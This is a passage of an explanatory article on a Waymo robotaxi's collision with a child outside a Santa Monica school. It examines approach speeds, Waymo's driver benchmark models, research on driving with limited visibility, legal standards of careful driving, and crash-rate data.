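NHTSA is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious, given the school, the time of day and the children around. It will examine how the system is meant to behave in and near school zones, including whether it keeps to posted limits. The comparison with a human driver cannot show whether the car was cautious enough, because the human in that comparison also starts at 17 mph.

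A rough calculation shows how much the impact speed depends on that starting speed. As in the earlier examples, every vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and the car starts braking 0.3 s after the girl comes into view. To slow from 17 to 6 mph before contact, the car must have been about 6.5 m away when she appeared. A driver who hits her at 14 mph from the same starting speed and distance must have started braking 0.35 s later than the car. The table gives the impact speeds for these delays at lower starting speeds, and adds an average driver with the 1.5 s thinking time given earlier.

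| Speed before she appears | Robotaxi (0.3 s) | Attentive driver (0.65 s) | Average driver (1.5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph | 15 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | 2 mph | 13 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time | 12 mph |
| 8 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The top row is Waymo's comparison, in which the robotaxi does clearly better than the human driver. In the lower rows, an attentive driver who had slowed to 13 mph would have hit the girl more gently than the robotaxi did from 17 mph, and one who had slowed to 12 mph would not have hit her at all. An average driver would have had to slow to about 8 mph to avoid her. The robotaxi would have stopped in time from 16 mph, so on these numbers the 15 mph limit would have prevented the collision if it had extended a little further up the street.

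Only Waymo's logs contain the actual distance and braking. Braking at 8 m/s² gives the same pattern for the robotaxi and the attentive driver. The calculation also assumes that the girl appears at the same distance and stays in the car's path, although a slower car would have given her more time to cross.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, made the argument about approach speed within days of the crash. He says in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and never needed a panic stop, or would have taken another route. He points out that young drivers react faster than old ones, but old drivers have much better safety records. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, asked Waymo to release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before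 she emerged.

A planner of the kind described so far could not have followed Koopman's suggestion of another route, because it only chooses the next few seconds of driving. It could have slowed down, though. A queue of five vehicles is about 35 m long, and passing it at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about 2 s longer, plus a little for braking and speeding up. The car had no passengers to delay.

Whether the car should have slowed depends on how likely a child was to step out. In the invented example of a car passing one van, the best speed was 16 mph if there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone was there and 13 mph if the chance was 1 in 100. Two drivers can therefore both reason correctly and choose different speeds if one assumes an ordinary street and the other assumes a school at 8:30, but the second driver's estimate is better for that morning.

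### What Waymo's two driver models can measure

For several years, Waymo has used NIEON, a model of a driver who is always sober and always watching the road. This is a much tougher standard than the average motorist. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced two papers on comparing its cars with human drivers, one of them about how quickly people respond when a crash is imminent. The modeled driver expects certain things to happen, for example that the lane ahead will stay clear. Surprise builds up when events depart from that expectation, and the driver responds when it reaches a threshold.

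The modelled driver's surprise at a hidden child begins when she comes into view. Until then, the driver has nothing to respond to and keeps the speed set at the start of the simulation.

Scanlon and colleagues (2026) compared Waymo's software with NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, in 16 simulated conflicts that started with a dangerous move by another road user. The software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. NIEON also made five of its remaining six collisions less severe. The software removed 93% of the serious-injury risk and NIEON removed 84%, with the software reducing the risk more in every event. The difference in collisions prevented is only two cases, so the consistent advantage in injury risk is the stronger result. Both results describe the response to a conflict that has already begun.

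In June 2026 Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a successor called the Reference Driver. Waymo says it can also model "proactive avoidance", in which a driver anticipates a risk and never enters the conflict. The Santa Monica comparison did not include this ability.

The Reference Driver builds on active inference, the theory behind the simulated driver who slowed for a parked bus. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe how it works at each moment:

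1. The driver judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it is growing, and misses changes that are too slow for the human eye.
2. The driver imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle, mostly ones that obey the rules of the road. Once the vehicle breaks a rule, the driver stops relying on it to obey.
3. If the current plan looks increasingly likely to end badly, surprise accumulates.
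4. When the surprise reaches a threshold, the driver compares new plans, including braking and swerving, and picks the best one found in the time available. Moving the foot from one pedal to the other takes 0.2 s.

In one simulated run, the car ahead brakes suddenly. The driver takes 0.6 s to notice, another 0.6 s to build up enough surprise to react and 0.2 s to change pedals, so braking begins after 1.4 s.

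The researchers compared the model with human behaviour in three situations:

| Situation | Human data | How the model compared |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | Published response times, and braking recorded on real roads | Responded sooner and braked harder in more urgent cases, as people do |
| An oncoming car cuts across the lane | 21 or 22 people per variant in a British driving simulator | Collided in 82% of runs of the hardest variant, in which most people also collided |
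| A car turns right into the lane without giving way | 26 people per variant in a Canadian simulator | Typical response times were mostly within 0.2 s of people's, without further tuning |

This is good evidence that the model reproduces how attentive people react to other cars. The third test is the most convincing, because the researchers had fitted the model only to the other two situations.

None of the three situations involves a pedestrian or an occlusion, and the other vehicle is always in view before the conflict starts. Removing the part of the model that assigns value to new information hardly changed its behaviour in these tests. That part makes the simulated driver slow down and look around an obstruction, so the comparisons with people did not test it. A supplementary simulation shows that this part matters when visibility is limited.

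Schumann and colleagues list several gaps in their model that are directly relevant to a case like Santa Monica. Its visual perception covers objects straight ahead and would have to be extended to people who move sideways into the road. The model's reasoning about several road users hidden behind obstructions also needs more work.

The choice of human data also matters. Each participant in the Canadian study met the conflict three times. Collision rates and response times changed significantly after the first encounter, which suggests that people had begun to expect the conflict. The researchers therefore used only each person's first response. First responses suit a model of a driver taken by surprise, but a careful driver outside a school at drop-off should be more like the participants on their second or third try.

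The Reference Driver model assumes that other road users will follow the rules, which raises a similar problem. When the researchers removed this assumption, the model avoided nearly every collision in the Canadian scenario. Human drivers need the assumption to keep traffic moving, and the model drives more realistically with it, but careful drivers rely on it less around nine-year-olds at a school gate.

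Waymo describes the model as a "careful, competent" driver, but the model's settings reproduce what ordinary people did in simulators, including their crashes. In the hardest variant of the oncoming-car test, a robotaxi could collide in three out of four runs and still do better than the model.

Simulating the Santa Monica collision with a driver who anticipates hidden children would require assuming a probability that a child is behind the Suburban. As with the parked bus in Engström and colleagues' model, a driver with a low initial estimate would approach at 17 mph, and one with a high estimate would approach more slowly. The result would depend mostly on that probability, which nobody has measured for school streets.

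Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can try different values. This is useful because the work is not independent. An earlier version, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), states that four of its authors worked for Waymo and that Delft received Waymo funding for part of the research.

### How people drive when they cannot see

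Observations of careful drivers could supply the speeds they actually choose, which the models lack. The oldest evidence comes from experiments in which people drove wearing a helmet with a visor that repeatedly blocked their view. As Engström and colleagues recount, Senders and colleagues found that people drove more slowly when the visor stayed shut for longer. When the speed was fixed and people could open the visor themselves, they kept it shut for shorter periods at higher speeds. In a later experiment, drivers also looked more often when following another car closely. Drivers who glance at a phone or screen look away for less time in a bend.

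People therefore slow down or look more as they become less sure about the road ahead. But a visor briefly hides the whole road, whereas a parked van hides a small area until the car is nearly past. Slowing for the visor keeps the driver's knowledge of the road up to date, while slowing for a van mainly leaves more room to stop.

Fewer studies have used actual blind spots, and those examined other questions. Narksri's recordings at blind junctions cover how drivers respond to a car that edges out. In the simulator experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, a pedestrian appeared in half of the trials, which probably made drivers much more alert than they would be on the way to work. Neither study shows how fast a careful person drives past a line of cars outside a school.

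Drivers also learn little about safe speeds from ordinary experience. Someone who passes such queues at 20 mph for years will probably never hit a child, because children rarely run out at the wrong moment. The driver therefore gets no sign that the speed was too high for the blind gaps. Even a good measurement of typical speeds would show only how fast people usually drive without hitting anyone, and regulators would still have to decide whether that counts as careful.

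### What the law expects of a careful driver

Under both the Highway Code and German law, drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. That rule does not settle the Santa Monica case, because the lane ahead of the car may have been clear well beyond its stopping distance. The danger came from the side, through a gap a few metres away.

Other rules deal with that danger more directly. California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent for the visibility and traffic, so driving 17 mph in a 25 mph zone can still be unlawful. A pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk must give way to vehicles that pose an immediate danger, but drivers still owe her due care. The Highway Code tells drivers on residential streets to look out for children running out from between parked cars. German law goes further and requires drivers to avoid endangering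 children, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake.

Some rules require a fixed action instead of a judgement. In Germany, drivers must slow to walking pace to pass a marked school bus that has stopped with its hazard lights flashing, even if they are coming the other way on the same carriageway. Walking pace is close to the speed the worst-case calculation gives when someone could run out from about a metre beside the car's path. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. A planner can follow such rules without estimating whether a child is there, as long as it recognises the bus and its signals.

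Robotaxis have had trouble even with rules of this kind. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, separate from the Santa Monica investigation, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency is also considering a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) says the petitioner supplied three video links as evidence, and it records no crashes. Compliance with speed limits and stop rules is much easier to check from the logs than whether driving was "reasonable or prudent."

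Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, someone drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a "competent and careful" driver. The court considers the circumstances that the driver could be expected to know about. For example, a person driving past a school at 8:30 on a weekday could be expected to know that children were arriving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 carries this standard over to self-driving cars by requiring the government's safety principles to aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

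UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, such as motorways, uses similar wording. Where it sets no specific requirement, the system must limit the risk of a collision at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. Its specific pedestrian requirement concerns someone who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. A pedestrian who runs out from behind a vehicle falls under the general standard, which sets no numerical threshold.

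NIEON is a good measure of the competence this standard requires, because it measures how quickly and effectively a driver responds. Whether a driver was careful depends mostly on what they did before there was anything to respond to. Mobileye's RSS does address that earlier behavior, since it has cars near a school expect pedestrians to jump into the road.

### The earlier collisions

Waymo cars had collided with hidden road users before the Santa Monica collision. Nyberg and colleagues describe three such collisions from 2023 and 2024, one with a cyclist and two with vehicles. These also caused only minor injuries.

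Another vehicle blocked the view in all four cases. A car's map can show a building on a corner, but not a delivery truck, so the planner has to work out these occlusions as it drives.

The three earlier cases are also closer to what the methods in this field handle best, because cars and cyclists usually travel along lanes in a known direction. Waymo has not made public whether its software allowed for hidden road users in those collisions.

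In Santa Monica, the girl was getting out of a car in the queue, so remembering that a gap had been empty would have helped little. With about a metre between the queue and the robotaxi, the worst-case speed limit for a running child would have been around 1 mph. The realistic aim on that street was a speed that made a collision unlikely and any impact mild, and the robotaxi did hit the girl, but the impact was mild.

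Four collisions are too few to compare robotaxis with human drivers. Crash reports also omit near misses with hidden road users, collisions that a careful approach prevented, and the thousands of queues that the cars passed without incident.

### What the crash totals show

There is far more data on robotaxis' overall safety record, nearly all of it from one company. US rules require companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but most companies do not disclose how far their cars drive. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers therefore cover only Waymo.

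| Source | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety data to June 2026 | Over 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse |
| Waymo's research, reported in July 2026 | Over 220 million | 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police |

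The first row uses Waymo's data from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and includes crashes regardless of fault. Waymo says the 82% reduction equals 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports the pedestrian figure and notes that, because reporting is inconsistent, there is no common standard for measuring such claims.

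The third row comes from the insurers' institute, which worked independently of Waymo apart from the mileage. The institute discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not really crashes. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that it compared the rest with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years. Austin was an exception, with a higher rate for Waymo than for human drivers. Even so, the institute also found a large reduction with stricter filtering, which makes it hard to dismiss Waymo's own figures as an artefact of the company's method.

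These low crash totals suggest that the cars do not often hit hidden people hard. They are much weaker evidence of how well the cars handle blind spots, because nobody sorts the crashes by whether the road user was hidden. Waymo's public data separates crash types, such as crashes with pedestrians, but it counts the Santa Monica collision the same as one with a person who had been in plain view.

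The same 93% reduction in pedestrian injuries could include a large or a small reduction for hidden pedestrians. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians over the same distance, 10 of them out of view until the last moment. A 93% reduction leaves seven injured. If all seven had been hidden, the robotaxis would have prevented every injury to visible pedestrians but only 30% of injuries to hidden ones. If only one had been hidden, they would have prevented 90% of injuries to hidden pedestrians.

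An overall reduction in crashes could also come mainly from strengths other than handling hidden road users. Robotaxis do not drive drunk, tired or distracted by phones, and their lidar can detect pedestrians on dark roads. These advantages matter most when the pedestrian is in the sensors' view.

The injury counts also mix mild and severe crashes. Fast braking often turns a serious collision with a hidden pedestrian into a minor one, as it did in Santa Monica. The crash then still counts as a pedestrian injury, but not as a serious injury. Impact speeds would show this benefit directly. The crash-severity chart on Waymo's safety site leaves out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because it measures how much the collision changed the car's speed, and hitting a person barely changes it.

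The benchmark is the average human driver in the same area, which includes people who were drunk, speeding or texting. If, hypothetically, such drivers caused 60% of the human crashes, careful drivers covering the same miles would have 40 crashes for every 100 in the benchmark. The insurers' 68% reduction would then be only a modest improvement on careful drivers, with 32 crashes against 40. Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian injuries would still be a large improvement, with 7 against 40.

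Rates per mile also don't measure how many blind spots a car passed or how fast it passed them. Two fleets could have the same pedestrian-injury rate even if one drove past school queues at 12 mph and the other avoided school streets.
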